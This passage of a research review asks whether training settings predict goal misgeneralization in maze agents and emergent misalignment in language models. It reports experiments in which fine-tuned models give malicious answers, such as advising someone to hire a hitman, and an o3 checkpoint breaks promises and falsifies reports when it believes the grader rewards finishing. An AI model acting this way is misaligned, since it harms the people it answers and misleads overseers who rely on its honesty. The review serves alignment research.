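Below the thresholds, agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they earned little of the real reward but scored highly on the proxy. The proxy score matters for the map because a low real reward alone could also come from an agent that gets lost.

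The two 10% thresholds are well above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. The safe share in one task is therefore a poor guide to the safe share in another, even when the tasks look alike.

The boundary may also be less sharp than it looks in the table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one Cheese in the Corner agent from each setting and tested it with the cheese in 122 places in the same maze. Some agents succeeded in part of the maze and failed elsewhere, and the successful part tended to grow with α. The main results are averages over seeds, and the same average could come from agents that all partly succeed or from a mixture of agents that succeed completely and agents that fail completely. Only the mixture would suggest a first-order transition.

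### Training on the levels with the most regret

Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 on every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and up to 0.9 when it isn't. The adversary here is a program that picks training levels to maximize regret, so it would pick distinguishing levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

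Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If an agent's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the lowest achievable, its average return on any later mix of levels is within the same tolerance of the best. This bound doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary could have chosen the later mix. The proof requires that the adversary finds the worst mix, the agent can see the whole level, and the reward is correct even on rare levels.

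Real adversaries are weaker. The researchers tested two:

- Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training mix, stores up to 4,096 with the highest regret, and trains the agent on those.
- ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each adversary came in two versions. One calculated the best possible return exactly by solving the level, and the other estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level.

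In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations prevented misgeneralization at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. But with estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels of that task, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and the estimate of the highest possible return is too low.

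Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method that picks the levels where the agent earns least. About 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store usually had unreachable cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary corner levels. The agents did poorly even when the cheese was in the corner. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero on unsolvable levels.

Regret-based training shifts the boundary partly because of how the axis is defined. The axis shows α, the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix, which the experimenter sets. The adversary usually gives the agent a larger share. The methods might look more alike if the axis showed the share that the agent actually trained on.

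### Training time and the appearance of the proxy

The boundary depends partly on when training stops. In Cheese on a Dish, with a share of 0.1%, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring an agent closer to the best possible return. But at lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

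In the same task, the boundary also depends on how the maze is encoded, so the reward lost by pursuing the proxy is not enough to predict it. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. When only one grid marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares, but extra copies made misgeneralization much more likely.

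Copying a grid doesn't change the levels or the rewards, so the first theorem gives the same answer in every case. But it does change how easily the network can learn to follow the dish. Similarly, in Ersoy and Wiesner's deep linear networks, the stronger of two features survived a stronger penalty than the other did, whether or not it was the one an experimenter would want.

The cheese's position on distinguishing levels can also be an axis. Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese to a square around the corner and varied the square's size. At every size, agents given ordinary training did badly when tested on the whole maze, while regret-based training helped in some cases.

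### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues studied how an agent shifts from one goal to the other during training. They removed the maze's inner walls, which left 11 × 11 open cells and 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions. With so few combinations, they could calculate the regret of any policy exactly. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it.

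The two axes were α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and the discount rate γ (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99). Reaching the cheese at step T earns γ^(T−1), so cheese ten steps away is worth 0.76 at the lowest γ and 0.91 at the highest. The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents with different seeds for each of the 12 combinations.

Apart from the random behavior at the start, they sorted policies into four main classes:

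| Policy | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner |
| Corner via cheese | Does the same, but picks a path through the cheese if there is one |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

"Corner via cheese" can look like the intended policy. If the mouse starts in row 6, column 6 and the cheese is in row 3, column 2, the mouse reaches the cheese under either policy. If the cheese is in row 8 instead, a mouse following "corner via cheese" goes to the corner and stays there without reaching the cheese. When both positions are random, the cheese is on a shortest path from the mouse's starting position to the corner in 4,235 of the 14,520 combinations, or 29%.

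Elliott and colleagues classify an agent by treating its policy as a point in a space. The space has four coordinates, one per direction of movement, for every combination of positions. Each class is a region of this space, and an agent belongs to a class if its distance from that region is less than 15% of the largest possible distance. Lowering this cut-off to 8.5% lengthened the measured time between "up or left" and "corner via cheese" by 43%.

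Agents typically kept one policy for a long time and then changed quickly to the next. They adopted "up or left" early, then "corner via cheese", then "cheese", though some skipped the middle stage. No agent passed through it when γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, and only some did when γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7.

These policies are mostly stages of a single run, though Elliott and colleagues call them phases. One agent, trained with an α of 0.6 and a γ of 0.98, was still following "corner via cheese" at step 2,000 and later learned to go to the cheese. Stopping training then would have left it with the wrong goal. So a map with training length as an axis would show both outcomes at this α, while a map of fully trained agents might show only one.

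### Complexity rises as regret falls

The researchers also estimated the LLC, the measure of a solution's complexity, for 25 agents trained with an α of 0.6 and a γ of 0.98. It averaged 28 for "up or left", 126 for "corner via cheese" and 329 for "cheese". The estimates for the last two varied considerably, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. Each drop in regret came with a rapid rise in the LLC. The overall size of the weights grew smoothly, so the rises in the LLC did not simply reflect weight size.

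Elliott and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to detecting a wrong goal. They estimated the LLC again using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where "corner via cheese" and "cheese" both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when an agent switched from one to the other. If this signal were reliable, it could reveal a change of goal without any levels that distinguish the two. But these estimates varied much more than the earlier ones, both between agents and within each stage.

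A simple formula fits the time of one of the switches:

steps before "corner via cheese" ≈ −180 + 688 × α + 15.1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With an α of 0.6 and a γ of 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. It has an R² of 0.993 and a worst error of about 9%. These figures are limited evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers fitted three constants to the same runs they used to measure the error, and at most ten of the 12 combinations included the switch. The formula also covers a change between two policies that both lead to the corner, so it doesn't predict when an agent will start going to the cheese. It implies that more distinguishing levels delay the switch, although Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α gives agents more incentive to abandon "up or left".

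### How much experience does the right goal need?

Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula to agents by replacing loss with regret and examples with trajectories, which are records of single attempts at a level. A Bayesian learner then prefers the simpler policy until the number of trajectories n reaches the point where

n ÷ log n = (LLC gap) ÷ (regret gap)

For example, the LLC gap between "corner via cheese" and "cheese" is 329 − 126 = 203. The two policies earn the same when the cheese is in the corner, so the regret gap is proportional to α. The first column of results below is for an assumed regret gap of 0.1 × α. The second is for 0.6 × α, which is close to the true value in the open grid at γ = 0.98, because "corner via cheese" misses the cheese on 71% of the levels with random positions.

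| Share α | Trajectories needed with a gap of 0.1 × α | Trajectories needed with a gap of 0.6 × α |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250,000 | 35,000 |
| 1% | 3 million | 440,000 |

Under either assumption, the learner needs about twelve times as much experience when distinguishing levels are ten times rarer. This prediction could be tested, but Elliott and colleagues did not train agents at such low shares. The calculation also assumes that the LLC gap stays at 203, although they measured it only at an α of 0.6.

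The formula's absolute numbers are no use for forecasting when an agent will switch. At an α of 0.6, it predicts the switch at about 4,800 trajectories, but a single training step in these experiments used 9,600. The agent still heading for the corner at step 2,000 had already generated about 19 million trajectories. Elliott and colleagues used the theory only to predict that regret would fall stepwise while the LLC rose, and this happened in the agents they trained.

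The formula does suggest where the tolerance in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues might come from. Their theorem takes as given that training stops some distance from the best return. According to the free energy formula, even an ideal learner accepts a regret gap of up to

(LLC gap) × log n ÷ n

in exchange for a simpler policy. With an LLC gap of 203, this is about 0.003 after a million trajectories, and it shrinks as experience grows.

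Elliott and colleagues conclude that an agent with the wrong goal may follow a different and simpler policy, which the learner prefers until it has enough experience, rather than just being a less polished version of an agent with the right goal. They describe goal misgeneralization as arguably an example of this. The results are consistent with their explanation, but an agent could also stay at the corner because gradient descent is slow to find the better policy.

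### Sudden switches under a faulty reward

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), used model size as the axis and found abrupt changes in agents' behavior. It tested nine rewards that only roughly matched what the designer wanted, in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. As agents became more capable, they did worse on the true objective in five of the nine cases, and in four of those their performance on it dropped suddenly.

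In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks slowed the other traffic slightly and merged. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, but the stopped car never reached its destination, and the average journey took longer.

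Greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and measured success by the game's own score. Larger networks generally steered better, survived longer and scored higher on both measures.

These experiments involve a misspecified reward, which is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. The stopped car scores well on its training reward because that reward is wrong. In the maze the reward is right, and a mouse that goes to the corner scores badly once the cheese moves. Training on more levels with the cheese away from the corner can fix the mouse, but more traffic of the same kind would not fix the car while the reward still favored stopping.

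The study's abrupt changes appear as a setting varies rather than over time, so they are closer to phase boundaries than the stages in the maze are. The study also shows how a map of goals in small networks could mislead, because the behavior of the smaller traffic agents gave little indication of what the larger ones would do.

### Axes that nobody has combined

Both maze studies depend on a proxy that the researchers chose in advance. They put the cheese in the corner, so they knew which levels would separate the two goals and which behavior to measure. For an agent trained on many varied tasks, someone would first have to think of the proxy. Regret-based training partly avoids this, since the adversary searches for levels with high regret rather than for a particular proxy. The method still needs a way to produce some levels where the goals conflict and a correct reward on those levels.

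The studies also leave a gap in the middle of the main axis. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares up to 10%, as well as 100%. Elliott and colleagues started at 40%, with a different algorithm and a simpler maze. Nobody has measured the LLC near the thresholds where ordinary training begins to produce the intended goal.

Neither study used learning rate, weight decay or network width as an axis. The maps therefore don't show whether the hyperparameters that separate memorization from generalization also separate a proxy goal from the intended one. The discount rate in Elliott and colleagues' experiments differs from these hyperparameters because it changes how much reward each policy earns. The order of training tasks could matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) proposes a method called latent policy gradients for predicting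 how that order affects an agent's goals.

A more complete map would be feasible in these small worlds. Each ordinary run of Cheese in the Corner took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. A grid with 20 values of α, 20 values of weight decay and 5 seeds per point would take 2,000 runs, or about 56 days on one processor. That is close to the computing time they used for their main experiments. Researchers could also report each seed separately, giving its return on distinguishing levels and how often its agent went to the corner, to show whether agents near the boundary split into two groups or change gradually.

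## Do training settings decide whether a language model becomes misaligned?

Training settings can determine whether a language model becomes misaligned, at least when researchers deliberately train it on harmful examples. The content of the data, the choice of model and the length of training have large effects, while the shape of the learning rate schedule seems to matter little. Most of the measured changes are gradual, and none is clearly a phase boundary in the physics sense.

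### Broad harm from narrow data

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

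These rates depend on a judge and a cut-off. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Betley and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the others as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The rates also depend on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions for the interesting answers they produced, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

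In two control experiments, models did not become misaligned in this way when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that models generalize from the intent the training examples imply, and that giving someone flawed code without a warning implies ill will.

Emergent misalignment differs from the wrong goals that the maze agents learned. A mouse that runs to the corner competently pursues one identifiable goal, whereas Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A phase diagram of emergent misalignment would show which training settings produce a general tendency to cause harm.

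### The same data can affect one model and not another

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They trained a second copy of each on secure code and defined emergent misalignment as a significant difference between the two copies' completions of 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would threaten the betrayer with a gun.

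Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three other models became misaligned with only one. Larger models tended to show larger effects (r = 0.67), which might suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to become misaligned.

But the threshold depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, though the test's questions about harm are also closer to medicine than to code. They cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3-32B on each kind of data. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used bad financial advice to train a model that insecure code had hardly affected.

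| Model | Narrow training data | Misalignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | About 42% | Chua and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Insecure code | Close to none | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bad financial advice | 40% | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |

The two Llama results come from different tests, so only the broad contrast between them is meaningful.

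The proportion of harmful data matters too. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause emergent misalignment. The variety of the harmful data may matter as much as the amount. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased misalignment.

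The same paper gives good evidence that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small set of directions in the internal signals was already associated with several kinds of harmful advice. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen something the model acquired in earlier training, which would explain why the same examples affect different models so differently.

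### A sudden turn during training

One line of work looks for the moment when misalignment begins, using the smallest possible change to the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, called rank 1, a layer computes

output = W × x + s × (a · x) × b

where x is the input, W the frozen weights and s a fixed multiplier. Training changes only the lists of numbers a and b. The adapter measures how far the input points along a, then adds a proportional amount of b to the output. If a model with one such adapter becomes misaligned, the change must have come through the single direction b.

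Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in this way. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, they found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, together with an abrupt change in the adapter. To detect such a change, researchers compare the adapter's position v at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

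turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

The result is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses direction.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They saw a spike near step 200, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. When they later made the same model misaligned a second time, they saw many peaks and troughs and no single turning point. This casts doubt on the spike as a warning sign, but the comparison is flawed because they measured the spike with a rank-1 adapter and misalignment with a larger, rank-32 adapter, which may have changed at a different time.

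*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also suggests an earlier start, reporting that the first training step already pushes the model toward broad misalignment. A sharp turn could still come later, since a steady push can take time to show in the model's answers. In either case, the turn would separate two stages of one run, not two phases.

### A false sign of history dependence

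Rao and colleagues also tested whether a model's history affects its response to the data. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed. The same risky data therefore produced two different outcomes depending on what came before, as one would expect near a first-order transition.

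But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues had matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third round, so the apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length. A phase diagram that uses the data mix as an axis needs harmful and harmless examples that differ only in harmfulness.

### Does misalignment arrive after the skill?

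If a model learns the narrow task first and becomes misaligned later, stopping early could prevent the misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested this by following Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through fine-tuning on secure and insecure code, with five seeds. Besides judging full answers, they measured the probability of a harmful choice, such as advising someone who is tired of their husband to hire a hitman instead of talking to him. This measure has no cut-off, so it can show small changes.

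The probability of a harmful choice changed in similar ways in the secure and insecure models for about 40 steps, then rose steadily in the insecure models. The insecure models' coding had begun to differ before step 40 and kept changing afterwards. Betley and colleagues conclude that the changes in coding and in harmful choices are too intertwined for early stopping to be a simple solution.

Schreiber and Goldstein reached a different conclusion. They found seven combinations of model and seed in which training on insecure code caused misalignment. For each one, they looked for the last checkpoint without a significant effect. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by then. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task at step 8 of 40 and was still aligned.

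Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as safe. A checkpoint counted as safe if 720 completions did not show a significant difference from the model trained on secure code. This test could miss a small rise in misalignment, and might have missed one that Betley and colleagues could see in the probabilities. Early stopping also worked much less well on medical advice. On average, the models had learned only 39% of the task when misalignment appeared, and none could avoid misalignment while keeping at least 90% of its task performance.

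Arnold and Lörch (2025) separated the overall change in a model's outputs into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this analysis, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and was the last part to deteriorate, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An order parameter that measures overall change in outputs would therefore mostly reflect style, and could indicate a transition well before the model became harmful.

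### Training loss matters more than the schedule

Duration may matter mainly because longer training fits the harmful examples more closely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code, several kinds of bad advice, and chemistry answers from a public forum. In most cases, each halving of the loss increased misalignment by about the same amount.

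The researchers then asked whether a different schedule for changing the learning rate during a run could lead to a better solution. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some lowered it and then restarted, and others moved it up and down in cycles. All these runs trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, which would suggest that it had learned the narrow task in a less harmful way.

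The largest difference in alignment score between two such runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended heavily on the number of test questions:

| Type of question | With 24 questions | With the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| General questions from users | 9.9 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| Questions about harm | 14.4 | 1.5 (320 questions) |

On the 320 questions about harm, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84, so the schedule explains little beyond what loss already explains. With only 24 questions, a researcher might have concluded that some schedules were much safer than others. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use only the original eight questions.

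The experiment tested the schedules on one model and one dataset, and their loss curves ended close together, so it doesn't show that every route to a given loss has the same result. A schedule that brought the model to a very different endpoint might still change the result.

The learning rate seems to matter. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between it and the secure version fell from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. This may be because the slower run ended with a higher loss. A model can write insecure code reliably long before its loss stops falling, so nearly equal performance doesn't imply equal loss. This could also explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between alignment and progress on the task, while Zhang and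 colleagues found a strong one between alignment and loss.

If misalignment depends on the loss rather than on the particular settings used to reach it, a map of learning rate against training time would show little more than curves of equal loss. Each curve would still correspond to a different level of misalignment for each model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the chemistry answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on those with the fewest votes.

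Weight decay separates memorization from generalization on many of the earlier maps, but its effect on misalignment has been tested only weakly. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that lowering weight decay from 0.01 to 0 had no effect, and cites this as a sign that emergent misalignment is distinct from grokking. But at a learning rate of 0.00001, which Zhang and colleagues used in a similar setup, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks each weight by only one part in ten million per step, so removing it could hardly have changed anything. A better argument against grokking is that misalignment leveled off when training continued past the first epoch, whereas grokking typically takes many epochs.

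### Suppressed misalignment can return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined training time with a second setting, the strength of a penalty against misalignment. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into many distinct features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected 20 features that could cause misalignment when strengthened or weakened in the original model, and reduce it when moved the other way in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with

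total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows with the square of how far each feature has moved from its original value in the harmful direction. Movement in the other direction adds no penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

At the highest strength in the table, 12% of the answers were incoherent. In other experiments, a lower strength (λ = 13,000) reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, with little loss of coherence or of the narrow skill.

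When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They suspected that later layers were compensating for the blocked features, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. A new search found other features in the same layer that could cause misalignment. Blocking these as well kept the misalignment rate lower, which suggests that the same behavior had returned through them.

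This experiment comes closer to a two-axis map than the others on emergent misalignment described here. If a map showed only single-epoch runs, some models in its aligned region would have become misaligned with more training, just as some networks in the memorization region on maps of modular addition would have gone on to generalize.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Developers don't normally fine-tune their models on harmful advice, but they do use reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's work. A model could learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The two goals earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so approval can be a proxy goal, like the corner in the maze. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls aiming for approval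 "reward-seeking" and measures how it changes as training continues.

The researchers needed situations in which the two goals conflict. Telling the model what the grader prefers is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize the test, so they fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, these preferences were reversed. If both copies follow their grader, the first will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones.

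The two preferences have to be opposed because a model that hears only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit(rate of the behavior when the grader favors it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

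They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor trended upward from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favor was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

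A test of honesty gave a more striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
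|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The individual percentages are not reliable estimates of the model's natural rate of dishonesty, because both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

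A later checkpoint might also absorb the documents better, which would widen the gap without any change in the model's goals. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient. The gaps between other authorities changed little, which supports their conclusion about absorption, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too.

The length of reinforcement learning is a valid axis for a phase diagram, because each checkpoint is the model developers would have if they stopped training there. But four checkpoints from one run can't show whether the change is sudden, or whether another run would follow the same course. What the model is rewarded for also matters. When gpt-oss-120b had been trained to cheat on coding tests, its average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison, Kimi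 K2.5's shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

### A boundary or a trend?

The 75% share of insecure code is the best candidate for a phase boundary, because it is a value of a training setting rather than a moment in a run. But a minimum share is weak evidence by itself. Even if misalignment rises smoothly with the share of harmful data, a test will first detect it at some share, and a larger test would detect it at a lower one. The experiments on memorized biographies provide stronger evidence of a boundary, because much longer training did not remove the threshold.

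The evidence for the apparent size limit of 200 billion weights is even weaker. With Llama-3.1-70B, the secure and insecure versions differed by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second difference was significant. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore label this model "partial", although both differences are in the same direction. Two seeds are too few to tell whether the outcomes form two groups, as they would near a first-order transition, or vary continuously.

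Researchers could settle some of this with a modest amount of compute by mapping outcomes along two axes, the share of harmful examples and the number of passes through the data. Rao and colleagues' financial dataset is a good starting point because it has a safe and a risky answer to every question, so researchers could change the share while keeping the questions fixed and the answer lengths matched. With a constant learning rate, one long run at each share would cover every number of passes.

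Using ten seeds for each of ten shares would require 100 runs. Each run would make five passes through 6,000 examples with a 14-billion-weight model. If the examples average 300 tokens, a run would take about half an hour on one processor, under the assumptions used earlier for full maps. All 100 runs would take just over two days on that processor. Testing each run at ten points, with 200 questions per point and five answers per question, would produce a million answers to judge, about as many as Schreiber and Goldstein collected.

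For each seed, the researchers should report the average alignment score as well as the share of answers below a cut-off, and record the training loss. If points with equal loss but different shares of harmful data had the same alignment score, the map would reduce to a single curve of alignment score against loss. If the scores differed, or if the seeds split into two groups at the same loss, the data mix would be determining which solution the model learns.

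## Could a dangerous regime be predicted before training?

So far, researchers have predicted unintended goals in advance only for agents in simple mazes, and only after training many similar agents. For large language models, they have predicted simpler traits, such as overusing formatting.

The main difficulty is that two solutions that act the same way in every training situation earn the same reward, so researchers can't tell them apart by their training scores. To map where networks learn the wrong goal, researchers can test trained networks in situations where the goals conflict, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by moving the cheese out of the corner, and assume that the results carry over to the next network. Otherwise, they need a theory of which solution training tends to produce when the rewards are equal.

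The free energy formula is such a theory, but it can only compare solutions that someone has already found. The formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted for the timing of one switch between policies also came from agents they had already trained. Other methods start from information that is available earlier:

| Starting point | What the method needs | What it predicts | How researchers tested it |
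|---|---|---|---|
| The training plan | Agents trained under similar plans | Which of two objects an agent will choose | 298 maze agents |
| A checkpoint before reinforcement learning | A few dozen scored groups of answers and one finished run | Which behaviors will spread | Language models, including 318 runs for gains in reward |
| The first part of a run | The loss curve | Whether the network will generalize later | Small transformers on modular arithmetic |

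### Predicting goals from the training plan

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 × 8 cells. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. The 24 test objects, some with colors or shapes that had never been part of a goal, make 276 pairs. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color,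 and agents trained on two goals were still drawn to features of the first.

To predict these preferences, their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each color and shape. In the simplest version, each number is the value of a feature, and an object's value v is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. The chance that the agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, is

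e^v ÷ (1 + e^v)

Training on a goal raises its value to a target level. Suppose the target is 4 and the goal is a red cross. Red could be worth 4 and the cross shape nothing, or each could be worth 2, and the agent would do equally well in training. In two dimensions, all the combinations that add up to 4 form a straight line. In ten dimensions they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The simulated training moves the ten numbers to the nearest point on that hyperplane, which mathematicians call a projection:

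new values = old values + ½ × (target − old value of the goal) × goal

Here "goal" is a list with a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for every other feature. The ½ splits the missing value equally between them. The table shows an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| Feature | Value at the start | After training on a red cross | After training on a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
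| Red | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. Training only has to add another 2, so the ring shape ends up with a value of 1. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent will pick the cross about 73% of the time, even though it trained on a ring more recently. Reversing the two stages reverses the preference. Brown and Young also found that a feature shared by both goals became more attractive and limited the appeal of the new feature, and that changing the order of the stages could change their agents' final preferences.

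Many combinations of values give the same reward, and this theory predicts that training will end at the one closest to where it started.

The full version also has a "saliency matrix" of 55 numbers, which describe how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. For instance, if shape has twice the salience of color, training on a red cross gives the shape a value of 3.2 and the color 0.8. Two more constants set the target level and the starting values. All 298 agents share these 57 constants, with no adjustment for individual agents.

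Brown and Young fitted the constants using only agents with one training stage, then successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Constants fitted to agents trained without distractors also worked for agents trained with distractors. The method predicted preferences much better than a version that used only the latest goal, so earlier training matters. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method. The order did affect some agents, but it explains only a small part of the differences in preferences.

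All the agents had the same type of network and the same training algorithm, with one random seed for each plan. This matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could switch a maze agent's preference between color and shape. The method also doesn't take learning rate, weight decay or network width as inputs, so it can't show where a boundary lies along those axes. Someone also has to list the features in advance, which is easy for colored shapes but much harder for the possible goals of a language model.

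### Predicting traits from a checkpoint

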